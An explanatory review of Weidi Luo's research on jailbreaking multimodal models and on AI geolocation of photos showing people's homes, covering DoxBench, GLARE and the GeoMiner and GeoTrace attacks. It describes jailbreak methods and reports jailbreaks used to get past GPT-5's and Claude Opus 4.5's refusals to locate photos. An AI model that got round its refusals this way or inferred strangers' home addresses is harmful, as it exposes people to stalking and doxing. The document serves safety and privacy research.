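# Weidi Luo's research on how AI models infer locations from photos

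## Luo's earlier safety work and the April 2025 test of OpenAI's o3

Image geolocation means working out where someone took a photo from what it shows, without using the coordinates that phones often store in the file. Clues include street signs, trees, road markings and building styles. Doing this well used to take practice, but general-purpose AI models now do it on request. They can help people place an unlabelled holiday photo, but they can also help someone work out where a selfie on a front porch was taken. This makes them a potential tool for doxing, which means finding or publishing someone's private identifying details, such as a home address, without consent.

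Luo's research on photo location concerns multimodal models, which are language models that take images as well as text. Some, including OpenAI's o3, are also reasoning models, trained to reason at length before they answer. In o3's system card, a safety document dated 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model can crop or transform a picture and search the web while it reasons. Eleven days later, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Doxing via the Lens* how accurately o3 could locate photos of people outside private homes. Weidi Luo, one of the paper's three equal first authors, had previously worked on jailbreaks.

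### Jailbreaks and guardrails

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give an answer that its safety training should make it refuse. By early 2024, researchers had many jailbreaks for text-only models, while work on multimodal models mostly looked for attacks that used the image. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the text attacks also worked on multimodal models. They had reason to suspect that they would, since a multimodal model contains an ordinary language model that handles the text.

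Their benchmark, JailBreakV-28K, starts from 2,000 harmful requests across 16 policy areas. The team used known methods to turn these into 89,940 text jailbreaks, tried each on eight language models, and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. To test the multimodal models, they paired each of the 5,000 with each of four images, making 20,000 test cases: a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photo and a generated image on the topic of the request. Another 8,000 test cases use attacks that work through the image itself.

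Luo and colleagues tested ten open models and used a separate model, Llama Guard, to judge whether each answer was harmful. They report an average attack success rate of 50.5% for the text attacks and 44% for the whole set. The 44% matches their results table, but the table's entries for the text attacks average about 56.5%, so the models did somewhat worse on those attacks than reported. The choice of image made little difference. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for instance, failed on between 64.8% and 66.4% of the text attacks, depending on the kind of image.

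Attacks through the image succeeded far less often, about 13% of the time on average in the same table. This roughly fourfold gap may partly reflect how the attacks were chosen, since the text attacks were the strongest 5,000 of nearly 90,000 and the team describes no comparable selection of the image attacks. The results support a narrower finding that text attacks already known to break language models often also work on the multimodal models built on them. SaFo Lab, co-author Chaowei Xiao's research group, lists the paper as accepted at COLM 2024, a conference on language models.

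*Visual-RolePlay* (2024), which appeared a month later with Siyuan Ma and Luo as joint first authors, returned to image-based attacks. Its attack pairs a generated picture of a high-risk character with harmless-sounding text that asks the model to play that character. It beat the strongest earlier image-based attacks by an average of 14.3%.

Luo's work turned to defence with *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), published at the language-processing conference ACL. AGrail is a guardrail for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands or clicking through websites. Before an action goes ahead, one copy of a language model proposes safety checks and a second copy carries them out or discards them. The system stores useful checks for similar actions later. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles, attempts to hijack the agent never succeeded on two test sets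 and succeeded 17% of the time on a third, while about 96% of harmless actions on the team's own benchmark went through. In some test cases, the action looks harmless in itself and only the situation makes it harmful, a difficulty that also arises with photos. For example, moving a file is fine unless the destination already contains a file with the same name.

### How a location question differs from a jailbreak

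In the first version of the doxing paper, Luo and colleagues compare the new risk of geolocation from photos with the older risk of jailbreaks. Both give an expert's abilities to someone who lacks them, but the information comes from different places. A jailbreak extracts knowledge that the model already holds and that its developer has tried to keep it from giving out. In geolocation, the model works out the private fact from a photo that the user supplies. A jailbreak also needs a specially built input, whereas a plain question may be enough to get a location.

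The contrast is slightly overstated, since a model needs a great deal of stored knowledge about places to interpret a photo. But none of that knowledge is secret or dangerous, so the usual remedy of training models to refuse requests that look harmful is poorly suited to geolocation. A question about where a photo was taken looks the same whether the picture shows a cathedral or a stranger's front door, and the person asking may well own the photo. In the JailBreakV benchmark, the harm came from the text of the prompt, and the image hardly mattered. Geolocation reverses that result, because an innocently worded question can be harmful depending on the photo.

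### The first test: 50 Street View photos

The version of 27 April 2025 uses 50 images from Google Street View, each showing a person outside a private home. The team gave them to o3 in ChatGPT, where the model could zoom into parts of a picture and search the web, and measured the distance between its answers and the true locations. o3 came within one mile for 30 of the 50 photos (60%) and within five miles for 42 (84%).

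The 60% result is based on o3's best answer for each image. The team tried several prompts per image (three according to the text, four according to one of the figures) and kept the most accurate answer. Someone looking for a stranger's house could not do this, because picking the most accurate answer requires knowing the correct location.

How much this selection raises o3's score depends on how similar its tries are. If they were independent, a model that landed within a mile on 26% of single tries would reach 60% on the best of three, since 1 − 0.74³ is about 0.6. With four tries, a single-try rate of 21% would be enough. If o3 gave the same answer to every prompt, the selection would change nothing and the single-try rate would be 60%. The actual rate must lie between these extremes, but the first version doesn't show where.

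The team also tried hiding clues in two demonstration photos from outside the set of 50, neither of which showed a home. In one, a tall steel cross stands in a lake near a church in Suzhou, China, with towers on the far shore. o3 found web pictures of the same cross and identified the exact spot. The researchers then pasted a man in a suit over the cross. In its visible reasoning, o3 flagged that the man might not belong in the picture and moved on to the skyline, the railing and the width of the water. It still identified Suzhou but picked the wrong lake.

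The other photo shows the lakefront in Cleveland, Ohio, from across railway tracks, with a wind turbine and a museum sign that identify the place. Luo and colleagues present it as a case in which the remaining clues were enough after they covered the main one. That reading is generous, because o3 then guessed Chicago first and Cleveland second. The mask gave limited protection, since anyone willing to check both cities would still have found the right one, but o3 no longer gave a confident answer. The team reports seeing the effect of masking repeatedly in similar experiments but gives no counts. The two worked examples show that an answer can depend on a single landmark, but not how often covering it would protect anyone.

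### The same test with one prompt per photo

A later test partly checks the 60% figure. For the enlarged paper, whose main dataset is the 500-photo DoxBench, the team again used 50 Street View images of people at private homes in various US states. The description nearly matches that of the April set, and the photos may be the same. Outsiders cannot check this because the team decided that Google's licence terms did not allow it to release the images. This time the team paired each photo with one prompt, drawn at random from four, and each model gave one answer. The team counted an answer as precise if it fell within 1,850 feet (564 m) of the true location, a radius taken from California's privacy law.

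| Model | Photos with a checkable address | Median error | Within 564 m, as published | Photos within 564 m, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 100% | 1.09 km | 34% | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 3.48 km | 22.91% | 11 |
| o3 without tools | 100% | 6.42 km | 16% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 2.75 km | 14% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 54% | 2.78 km | 11.11% | 3 |

The last column is recalculated because the published figures contain a small inconsistency. The paper defines the measure as a share of all 50 photos, so every figure should be a multiple of 2%, but those for GPT-5 and o4-mini are not. They match 11 out of 48 and 3 out of 27, where 48 and 27 are the numbers of photos for which those models gave a usable address. Over all 50 photos, GPT-5 scores 22% and o4-mini 6%, which lowers the average across the five rows from the published 19.6% to 18.4%. The figures for o3 do not change.

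The 60% and 34% figures measure different things, so the lower one does not show a decline or correct the earlier result. In April, an answer counted as correct if it was within one mile of the right house. The later run used a radius of 564 m, which covers about one-eighth of the area, so an answer 1 km away would succeed in April and fail in the later run. The April figure is also based on the best of several answers, while the later one is based on a single answer.

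The median error is a better way to compare the two results. With tools, half of o3's errors in the later run were 1.09 km or less, which is under a mile. So o3 probably still placed around half of the photos within a mile with a single prompt and nobody picking the best answer. This is uncertain because the team dropped outliers before computing distances in another of its tables and may have done so here. If the two sets of photos are alike, picking the best answer in April inflated the result by less than it could have in the worst case. But the sample is small, and a standard 95% confidence interval for 17 successes out of 50 is about 22% to 48%.

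o3 located 17 photos to within 564 m with tools, but only 8 without them. Testing it on these photos through the API without tools would have missed more than half of those a ChatGPT user could locate this closely.

### Earlier studies of the same risk

Luo and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of location leakage, meaning a model's disclosure of a private location that the person sharing the photo did not mean to reveal. Taken broadly, the claim is hard to defend. In *Mission: Impossible* (2025), which had circulated as a preprint since 2024, Liu, Deng and colleagues had already treated photo geolocation by multimodal models as a privacy threat and stressed that people without technical skill could use it. Their system, ETHAN, prompts a model to reason step by step. It placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km of their true location and won 85.4% of its games of GeoGuessr,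 an online game of guessing locations from street imagery. They were more cautious about their results than many researchers in the area, and wrote that the absolute accuracy of the models they tested was often low.

Other researchers had studied related questions. In 2024 Tömekçe and colleagues studied how well multimodal models infer private attributes of a photo's owner, including location, from ordinary images posted online. Also in 2024, Mendes and colleagues looked at how precisely a model should disclose a location in conversation and whether it could moderate itself. Early in 2025 Jay and colleagues measured how well models geolocate Street View images, and gave some models extra tools. At about the same time, Huang and colleagues wrote a paper with "privacy risks" in its title. One of them, Jieyu Zhao, also co-wrote the doxing paper.

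In the enlarged paper, the team discusses most of these studies as "concurrent" work and objects that they mainly measured geolocation skill on landmarks, tourist sights and street scenes. The distinction is fair, because a model's ability to recognise a famous square does little to help a stalker find where someone lives. The team also criticises some of the earlier studies for relying on low-resolution Street View images, which is awkward because its own project began on Street View, even if it did not necessarily use the same low-resolution service. The team still has a valid but narrower claim to be first, because it tested a reasoning model with image tools, less than two weeks old, on photos chosen because they show people at their homes.

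### What OpenAI tested and said

The first version also stated that OpenAI's system card for o3 had left this risk out. The card's chapter on observed safety challenges supports this, since none of the safety evaluations that OpenAI ran itself and described there measured whether the model would work out where a photo was taken. The evaluations involving images covered sexual content, self-harm, the identification of people, and conclusions that a picture cannot support, such as which of two people is more dangerous. o3 refused every straightforward request to identify a person and 95% of those designed to trick it. It also gave no unsafe answers in the two personal-data categories of the standard refusal test.

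The German technology news site heise reported in *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* that OpenAI's announcement of the new image features did not mention localisation, though many users were already trying it out. Asked about misuse, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and has safeguards meant to stop them from identifying private individuals in images. A question about where a photo was taken may not trigger either protection, because it names nobody and does not mention an address. In the later test on 50 Street View photos, o3 gave a checkable address for every photo, both with and without tools.

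## DoxBench: how the enlarged study measured location leakage and what it found

The April 2025 test covered one model and 50 images. Luo and colleagues followed it with DoxBench, a set of 500 photos taken in California, each with its true coordinates and a privacy label. They released part of it in June 2025 and the rest that August. Their 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR reports results for 11 models in 13 configurations, because the team ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 both with and without reasoning.

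### The attacker, the risk levels and the photos

Luo and colleagues assume an attacker who has only a photo from social media, with no coordinates in the file and no name, IP address or list of friends for the person who posted it. The attacker is comfortable with technology but has no expertise in geolocation, and can use any commercial or open model, including its zoom and search tools. Many real stalkers would start with more information, and one who already knew which town the person lives in would have far less ground to search.

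The team sorts photos by whether they show a home or its immediate surroundings, such as a porch or a fenced backyard, where people can reasonably expect not to be watched. It also sorts them by whether one identifiable person is the main subject, which rules out crowds and passers-by. Level 1 photos show such a person away from home, level 2 photos show a home without such a person, and level 3 photos show both. Luo and colleagues rank homes above people because a person in a café soon leaves, while a home address can stay accurate for years.

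Team members took all the photos with iPhones in and around San Francisco, San Jose, Sacramento, Los Angeles, Irvine and San Diego, some on foot and some from a passing car. They posed for more than 100 of the scenes themselves, as selfies or as if a friend were holding the camera. Four annotators then assigned the labels by majority vote. The team took particular care to include identifiable features in the scenes, such as house numbers and licence plates. This makes DoxBench a good test of whether models use such clues, but the results probably overstate how often models could locate an ordinary photo.

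### What California's privacy law covers

Each level also has a legal basis, mainly in the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). For level 1, Luo and colleagues cite the Act's provisions on geolocation data and "precise geolocation", which counts as sensitive, along with the definition of personal data in the EU's GDPR. For level 2 they cite the CCPA provision that makes a postal address personal information, and for level 3 they cite all of these. Their main accuracy measure, the precise-location rate, is the share of all photos that a model places within 564 m of the true location, a radius also taken from the CCPA.

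The CCPA fits this kind of inference only loosely. The team says "precise geolocation" means data derived from a device, which clearly includes the coordinates a phone writes into a photo file. A model's guess comes from what the picture shows, and calling it device-derived because a phone took the picture stretches the wording. The provision on postal addresses better fits a correctly inferred home address. The CCPA also regulates businesses that handle consumers' data, so it would generally not apply to a private person who uses a chatbot to find a stranger's house, though other laws might. An AI company could fall under the Act, but a model's accuracy does not determine whether the company has broken it. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a report on AI geolocation, describes accountability as a challenge that needs urgent attention.

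Luo and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude from the accuracy figures that reasoning models can "enable CCPA violations". The radius is still useful simply as a measure of distance. A circle of that size covers almost exactly one square kilometre, which can hold hundreds of homes in a suburb. An attacker may still have to search widely even when an answer counts as precise.

### How GLARE works

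The precise-location rate ignores how far off the other answers are, and an average error ignores the photos for which a model gives no answer. The team designed GLARE to combine the two. It measures, in bits, how much a model narrows the search for a location, and each bit halves the area left to search. The formula is:

GLARE = 100 × [H + r × log₂(A ÷ (π × m × d))]

Here r is the response rate (the share of photos for which the model gives a checkable address), m is the median error, d is the mean error and A is the Earth's land area, about 149 million km². H equals −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r). The factor of 100 only makes the scores easier to compare, so a published score of 1,634 "bits" is 16.34 actual bits. All scores below are in actual bits.

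GPT-5 in the Top-1 setting, where a model gives one address per photo, shows how the parts fit together:

- Its median error is 4.35 km and its mean error 11.26 km, so π × m × d is about 154 km².
- The Earth's land area is about 968,000 times as large, which is worth 19.9 bits.
- GPT-5 answered for 78.41% of photos, which reduces this to 15.6 bits.
- H adds 0.75 bits, for a total of 16.3.

The non-expert humans in the main study scored 13.1 bits, equivalent to narrowing the Earth's land to about 17,000 km² for someone who always answers. On the same basis, GPT-5's score is equivalent to narrowing it to about 1,800 km², roughly a ninth of that area.

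Much of any GLARE score comes from using the whole world's land as the starting point, which no real attacker would face. California has about 1/370 of that land, so placing a photo somewhere in the state is worth about 8.5 bits. Scaled by the response rate, that makes up 6.7 of GPT-5's 16.3 bits. The team also asked for addresses in the US format, with a state and ZIP code, which gave every model a strong hint about the country, worth about 4 bits.

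A separate problem is that the H term can overstate leakage. Whether a model answers can itself reveal something about a location, for instance if it answers only when a street sign is visible. H is the most anyone could learn this way, but GLARE always adds the full amount. A model that refused half of all photos at random would gain a whole bit, although its refusals would reveal nothing. In practice, H adds little to the scores and hardly changes the ranking. An earlier version of the paper left it out of the results table, which gave o3 15.6 bits instead of 16.3.

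### Do most models beat non-expert humans?

For the human baseline, the team recruited 268 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants could search the internet but had less than six months' experience of working out locations from photos. Their precise-location rate was 6.01%. With one address per photo (Top-1), the rate was about three times as high for Gemini 2.5 Pro (19.73%) and GPT-5 (17.40%). With three addresses per photo (Top-3), GPT-5 reached 22.03%.

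These percentages do not fit a total of 500 photos. GPT-5's figures match 79 and 100 photos out of 454, which suggests that the team left out the 46 photos whose main clues are reflections and scored them separately. With this many photos, the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 is within the margin of error.

Luo and colleagues write in the abstract that "most of these models" outperform non-expert humans. In the Top-1 results, this is true for the precise-location rate, where 8 of the 13 configurations beat the human baseline, but not for GLARE, the team's own combined score, where only 4 do. The table gives these results. The team removed outliers before calculating the errors.

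| Model | Response rate | Median error | GLARE (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.63 km | 17.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.07 km | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.35 km | 16.3 |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.46 km | 16.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.86 km | 12.2 |
| o4-mini | 53.8% | 7.04 km | 11.1 |
| QVQ-Max | 66.7% | 24.02 km | 10.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.4% | 26.32 km | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.4% | 9.62 km | 4.4 |
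| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0% | 30.04 km | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.40 km | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 15.6% | 3.36 km | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 9.5% | 1.00 km | 2.7 |

The human score of 13.1 bits falls between those of o3 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the main text, Luo and colleagues instead compare humans with the average reasoning model, which scores 14.2 bits. They leave Claude out of this average because it answered so rarely, although GLARE is supposed to take response rates into account. Two of the five remaining reasoning models, o4-mini and QVQ-Max, score below humans. GPT-4.1 comes second overall but is not a reasoning model, so the risk extends beyond the reasoning models that the paper focuses on.

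The Top-3 results are harder to compare with the human baseline because the models get three chances to land near the right place, yet the team compares both Top-1 and Top-3 results with the same human score. If the participants gave one address per photo, a fair comparison would allow them three as well. The Top-3 figures still help gauge the danger, since an attacker could well check three addresses. Even with the extra guesses, only 6 of the 13 configurations beat the human GLARE score.

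### Refusing to answer and being unable to

A low GLARE score can be misleading. GPT-4o scored only a third as high as Llama 4 Maverick, but it is more dangerous to someone when it does give an address for their photo. It gave an address for only 58 photos (13%), but half of those answers were within about 400 m of the truth. It also named the right census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood, for 29 photos. Llama 4 Maverick answered far more often but typically missed by about 31 km.

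An experiment in the earlier version of the paper suggests that GPT-4o declined some photos that it could locate, as well as some that it could not. When the team had the model reason about visible clues first, its response rate rose to 52% and the number of photos placed in the right tract rose from 29 to 57. The median error also rose, to about 3 km, so many of the other photos it had been declining were harder.

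The earlier version also had a smaller human comparison, limited to 30 photos that every model had answered, so refusals did not affect the results. Five computer science undergraduates had up to five minutes per photo and could use Google Lens, Maps and Street View. They scored 15.8 bits, and all eight systems in the comparison scored higher. However, the students' median error of 9.5 km was lower than that of either Llama model. Later work has repeated one statistic from this test, that a model's average error was 21 times lower than that of non-experts. That figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight.

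In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, another team, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), tested five commercial models on DoxBench photos before applying their own defence. GPT-5 and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.5 refused many location requests, so the team used jailbreaks on those two. With the jailbreaks, GPT-5 placed 19.1% of the level 3 photos within 1 km of their true location, and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 19.4%. On the subset the team calls the most fragile images, the figures were 20% and 23%. These results are not directly comparable with the precise-location rates above, because a circle with a 1 km radius covers about three times the area used for those rates.

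Claude's result matters most because it shows that a low response rate protects people only while the model keeps refusing. Earlier Claude models were near the bottom of the GLARE table largely because they seldom answered, but when the newer model did answer, it was about as accurate as GPT-5.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who has three photos from the same post. GPT-5 wrote an analysis of each photo, and a newer model, GPT-5.4, combined them, placing 33.33% of the undefended sets within 1 km. The team reports using 50 sets, but no whole number of sets out of 50 gives that percentage, so the result probably comes from fewer. The test did not require GPT-5.4 to locate photos by itself, and the single-photo scores all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Current models may do better.

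### Whether homes are harder to locate

Luo and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the privacy risk rises. In Top-1, the precise-location rate was 11.1 percentage points lower at level 2 than at level 1, and a further 2.8 points lower at level 3. GLARE fell by 1.6 bits and then 2.1 bits over the same steps. This is plausible, since a photo taken in a public place is more likely to contain a shop sign or a landmark than one taken in a residential street. The pattern is not evidence that the labels are sound, although the team presents it that way. The labels describe how private a scene is, and a well-labelled set could just as easily have shown no link between privacy risk and difficulty.

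Wang and colleagues contradict the first part of this finding. They left level 1 out of their tests because, they say, models have "extremely limited localization capability" on those images, but they give no level 1 scores. Luo and colleagues measured all three levels and found level 1 the easiest, so the published evidence supports Luo's team. The disagreement may come from the earlier version of the doxing paper, which described level 1 predictions as "more spatially diffuse".

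The newer measurements do make it possible to check the smaller drop from level 2 to level 3. The table shows the share of undefended photos that each model placed within 1 km and within 25 km of their true location.

| Model | Level 2, within 1 km | Level 3, within 1 km | Level 2, within 25 km | Level 3, within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 19.1% | 78.2% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.8% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 56.8% |
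| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 18.2% | 80.2% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.9% | 16.8% | 61.4% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 6.9% | 59.4% | 29.8% |

All five models found the right general area less often at level 3. But three of them placed more level 3 photos within 1 km, the distance that matters more to someone looking for a house. Having a person in the photo therefore seems to offer little protection against the closest guesses, even if errors are larger overall for these photos.

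### Where the results apply

DoxBench covers a single US state, and accuracy elsewhere may be very different. Wang and colleagues also ran the five models on a separate set of Street View images from 88 countries, and the models placed between 2% and 11% of those images within 1 km of the correct location. The images and the wording of the request differed too, so location alone may not explain the lower scores. Even so, DoxBench could overstate the risk for someone living outside the United States.

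All the photos also came from recent iPhones at high resolution, while social media platforms often shrink and compress uploads. This difference may have little effect on how often models place a photo within 1 km. When Wang and colleagues resized and compressed the undefended photos in their fragile subset, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still placed 20% and 23% within that distance, the same as before. However, GPT-5's average error rose from 20 km to 68 km, so some of its misses became much worse.

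The set contains no private interiors, although the team's definition of a private space includes them. The results therefore do not apply to a photo taken in a bedroom or kitchen, where the only clue to the location might be the view through a window. The full dataset has been public since August 2025, so later models may have trained on some of its photos. Their high scores on DoxBench could partly reflect memorization, which would not help them locate a new photo.

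## How the models work out where a photo was taken

Suppose a photo shows a yellow tram with a route number on a steep street, tiled house fronts and a bakery sign in Portuguese. The sign suggests a Portuguese-speaking country, the tram and the tiles make Lisbon the most likely city, and the route number narrows the search to the streets along one line. Luo and colleagues call this clue-based reasoning, in which a model names visible details and combines them with stored knowledge to infer a place. They see it as one of two causes of location leakage. The other, they argue, is that nothing in the models stops them from using private clues such as house numbers.

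### Whether the models follow the clues they name

To check that models work this way, the team collected the written reasoning of o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Three people and GPT-4o each judged whether the model in each sample had used visual clues to reach its prediction. The people found that it had in 98% of samples, and the team reports 97.7% agreement from GPT-4o.

This test was easy to pass because almost any explanation of where a photo was taken will mention something in the photo. The samples may also have been favourable. In the earlier version of the paper, the team describes choosing 30 cases in which the model had named the right metropolitan area. In the final version, the team doesn't say how many cases it used.

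A model's written explanation may also differ from the process that produced its answer. *GeoRC* (2026), a benchmark of geolocation reasoning, compares models' explanations with those of human experts. In the low-scoring explanations, models tended to cite details to justify a place they had already guessed, and some of those details, such as a blue sky with white clouds, could not have helped. The experts instead considered several places that fitted a detail and then narrowed them down. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same benchmark and describes cases in which earlier systems named the right place but gave faulty reasoning for it.

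A model may still have relied on the reasons it gave, even if they differ from an expert's. Removing a clue and asking again tests this more directly. In an example from *GeoCloak* (2026), a model correctly placed a photo in Columbus, Ohio, and cited a group of luxury storefronts first. After the researchers removed that clue, the model gave the same answer and cited other details. In the masking trials of April 2025, however, covering the main landmark changed o3's answers. A model's explanation alone therefore does not show whether its answer depends on the clue it cites first.

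### Telling ordinary models to reason about clues

Luo and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment on non-reasoning multimodal models. They told the models to analyse the visible clues before answering and compared the results with those from a plain question. With the instruction, the Top-1 precise-location rate rose by 4.91 percentage points for photos where a model had already given an address and by 11.17 points for photos where it had not.

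The second gain is less impressive than it looks because its baseline is zero by construction. A photo without an address cannot count as precisely located, so the rate for that group could only stay at zero or rise. Models' answers also vary from run to run, so repeating the plain question might have produced some correct answers. A fair comparison would need to include that repeat run.

The 4.91-point gain is a better measure of how much the instruction improved the models' reasoning, because accuracy on those photos could have fallen as well as risen. The larger figure still matters for privacy. The models located about one in nine of the previously unanswered photos to within 564 m, which exposes the people in them whether the models reasoned better or only became more willing to answer.

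### ClueMiner and the missing privacy mechanism

To find out which clues the models use, the team built a tool called ClueMiner. It sorts clues into categories without a list fixed in advance:

1. A model examines a photo and lists the clues it sees, with a short analysis.
2. An analyser model compares these clues with a memory of category names and definitions, which starts small and grows.
3. The analyser adds a category if something is missing, merges or corrects existing ones, or leaves the memory alone.
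4. After the last sample, o4-mini assigns every clue to one of the finished categories so that the team can count them.

The team ran this on 596 samples and ended with 102 categories. The list stopped changing at sample 552, which suggests that it was nearly complete. But a list that was still changing about once every 15 samples could also go 44 samples without a change by chance.

The ten most common categories of clue include regional visual styles, architecture, vegetation, lighting and road layout. They also include more revealing details, such as licence plates, street signs, traffic-regulation signs, house numbers and waste bins. Luo and colleagues conclude from the models' frequent use of these details that the models have no mechanism for avoiding privacy-related clues.

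The count doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It records the clues that models mentioned after the team told them to list clues. It also depends on the photos, because the team deliberately included house numbers and licence plates when composing the scenes. A high count also doesn't show that a clue led to an accurate answer. When the team analysed o3's answers on the 50 Street View photos, street layout was the most common clue both overall and among answers within a mile of the correct location.

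Several models gave no address for most photos, and GPT-4o gave none for some that it could probably locate. Refusing the whole request protects privacy, but crudely and unreliably.

The evidence does fit the narrower claim that models which agree to answer show no sign of avoiding private clues. Confirming this would require pairs of photos that differ only in one private detail, such as whether a licence plate is legible. If a model were more accurate when the plate was legible, that would show it was using the plate. The ClueMiner analysis doesn't include such a comparison.

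### Web tools, reflections and video frames

Some of the team's other experiments tested how far clue-based reasoning can go. For one of them, the researchers gathered photos on which o3 had failed through the API, either missing by more than 30 km or giving no checkable address. They drew ten at random from each risk level and tried them again in ChatGPT, where o3 could use its tools. With one address per photo, the mean error fell from 169 km to 43 km and the median from 64 km to 27 km. o3 named the right census tract for nine photos, up from one. (Even one success is odd in a set chosen for failure, and the team does not explain it.)

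The hard photos were chosen from earlier failures, which are partly bad luck, so a second attempt would probably have gone somewhat better even without tools. The team reports no such attempt, so how much the tools helped is unknown. The Street View photos were not selected this way, and o3 still placed about twice as many within 564 m with tools as without them. Tools therefore probably help, but o3's median error on the hard photos was 27 km, which means it had the wrong part of the region for many of them.

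Web search can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In one case from *Where on Earth?* (2025), a geolocation benchmark, GPT-4o overlooked the types of tree and the style of fencing when it had web search, and answered incorrectly. Without search, it noticed both and answered correctly. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the key details but stopped searching too early to find the exact place.

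Another experiment used 46 photos in which the main clues appear in reflections, such as those in windows or car bodies. The idea came from a widely reported 2019 case in which a stalker located a Japanese singer through a reflection in her eyes. o3 was the most accurate model on these photos, with a median error of 4.7 km. It placed six in the right census tract and two in the right census block, which is roughly the size of a city block. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger median error, 8.8 km, but a higher GLARE score because it answered more often.

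These scores probably come from the Top-3 setting, because the total bits for the four reasoning models in the results table exceed the total that the team's Top-1 average implies for all seven. If so, they should be compared with o3's Top-3 median of 2.7 km on the main photos, which would mean that reflections made the task harder. The reasoning models' average precise-location rate in Top-1 also fell to 3.5% on these photos.

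In the team's worked example, o3 identified a district of Los Angeles partly from towers reflected in the sensor of a self-driving car. Its visible reasoning also referred to the trees and to the company's cars operating in that area. The example shows that o3 can interpret a distorted reflection, but not that it could have identified the district from the reflection alone.

The team also tested o3 on two frames from a video of a home, recorded from a fixed position. The model returned the exact address when given both frames, but missed by 3.2 km and 2.6 km when given one at a time. Since the camera stayed in place, the improvement presumably came from something that changed between the frames, or from chance variation between runs. One example cannot show which, but it suggests that someone who judges each picture on its own may underestimate what several reveal together.

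### GeoMiner: passing clues from one model to another

In GeoMiner, the team's own attack, one model extracts clues from the photo and another uses the clues and the photo to predict the location. In the earlier version of the paper, Luo and colleagues tested it with two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. In Top-1, GLARE rose by 7.0 bits for GPT-4o and 6.4 bits for Llama 4 Scout, enough for both to overtake o4-mini. In Top-3, GPT-4o with GeoMiner also overtook o3.

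The baseline for these gains is the average of two earlier results, one from the plain question and one from the instruction to reason about clues. This makes GeoMiner look better than a comparison with the instruction alone would. For instance, GPT-4o's response rate with GeoMiner was 44 points above the average, which implies a rate of about 77%. The instruction alone had brought it to 52%, so GeoMiner added about 25 points.

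Much of the improvement seems to come from the models answering more often. Compared with the instruction alone, GeoMiner raised the number of correct neighbourhoods and streets by about 20%, while GPT-4o's response rate rose by nearly half. In later tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second role, GeoMiner also increased leakage over the plain question, even though Gemini already gave an answer for most photos and reasons at length by itself.

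Text with a photo can have a similar effect. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, tested models on Korean street views, either alone or with one of two kinds of caption. Captions with revealing details raised accuracy substantially, and the type of input mattered more than the model's size or design. Luo's attacker has only the photo, so the DoxBench results may understate the risk for people who describe their surroundings when they post.

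### GeoTrace: the same question worldwide

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested clue-based reasoning on 525 outdoor photos from six world regions, including 97 from DoxBench. They removed famous landmarks and content that directly gives away the location. Their attack, GeoTrace, has a model list clues before it guesses, then narrow the location from country to street using web search.

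Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of the photos within 1 km of their true location, with a median error of 9 km. GPT-5-mini placed 16.95% within 1 km, with a median error of 29 km. Both are relatively cheap models, and the whole process cost 12 to 18 cents per photo.

Shi and colleagues also compared GeoTrace with simpler methods, including GeoMiner, using GPT-5-mini throughout.

| Method | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
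|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.62% | 39.24% | 53.52% |
| Plain question with web search | 11.05% | 37.52% | 53.90% |
| GeoMiner | 9.33% | 48.00% | 66.86% |
| GeoTrace | 16.95% | 48.38% | 66.86% |

GeoMiner helped GPT-5-mini find the right area much more often than the plain question did, but it placed only nine more photos within 1 km, a difference that could be chance. Web search placed 18 more photos within 1 km but did not improve the broader results. GeoTrace combines clue extraction with search and did well at both scales. Since GeoMiner has no search step in Luo's design, GeoTrace's lead at 1 km may come as much from search as from better reasoning.

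These results support an important part of Luo's account. Having a model extract clues first also improves the answers of a newer model, and on photos taken well beyond California. Almost a fifth of the photos come from DoxBench, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

The study also examines which clues matter at different levels of accuracy. When Gemini-3-Flash placed photos within 1 km of their true location, signs appeared in its reasoning for 69.2% of them and small pieces of infrastructure for 65.7%. For photos it placed only roughly, the most common clues were the type of environment (79.7%), plants (75.4%) and climate (75.4%). The model thus seems to identify the region from broad scenery and the exact spot from small local details. ClueMiner's single ranking doesn't show this difference because it lists vegetation and street signs together without relating either to the size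 of the error.

The prominence of signs also shows that the filtering left some strong hints in place. One of the published photos shows a ship with a legible name and a sign that mentions California. The percentages for the precise group fit 143 photos, but the reported accuracy gives 135.

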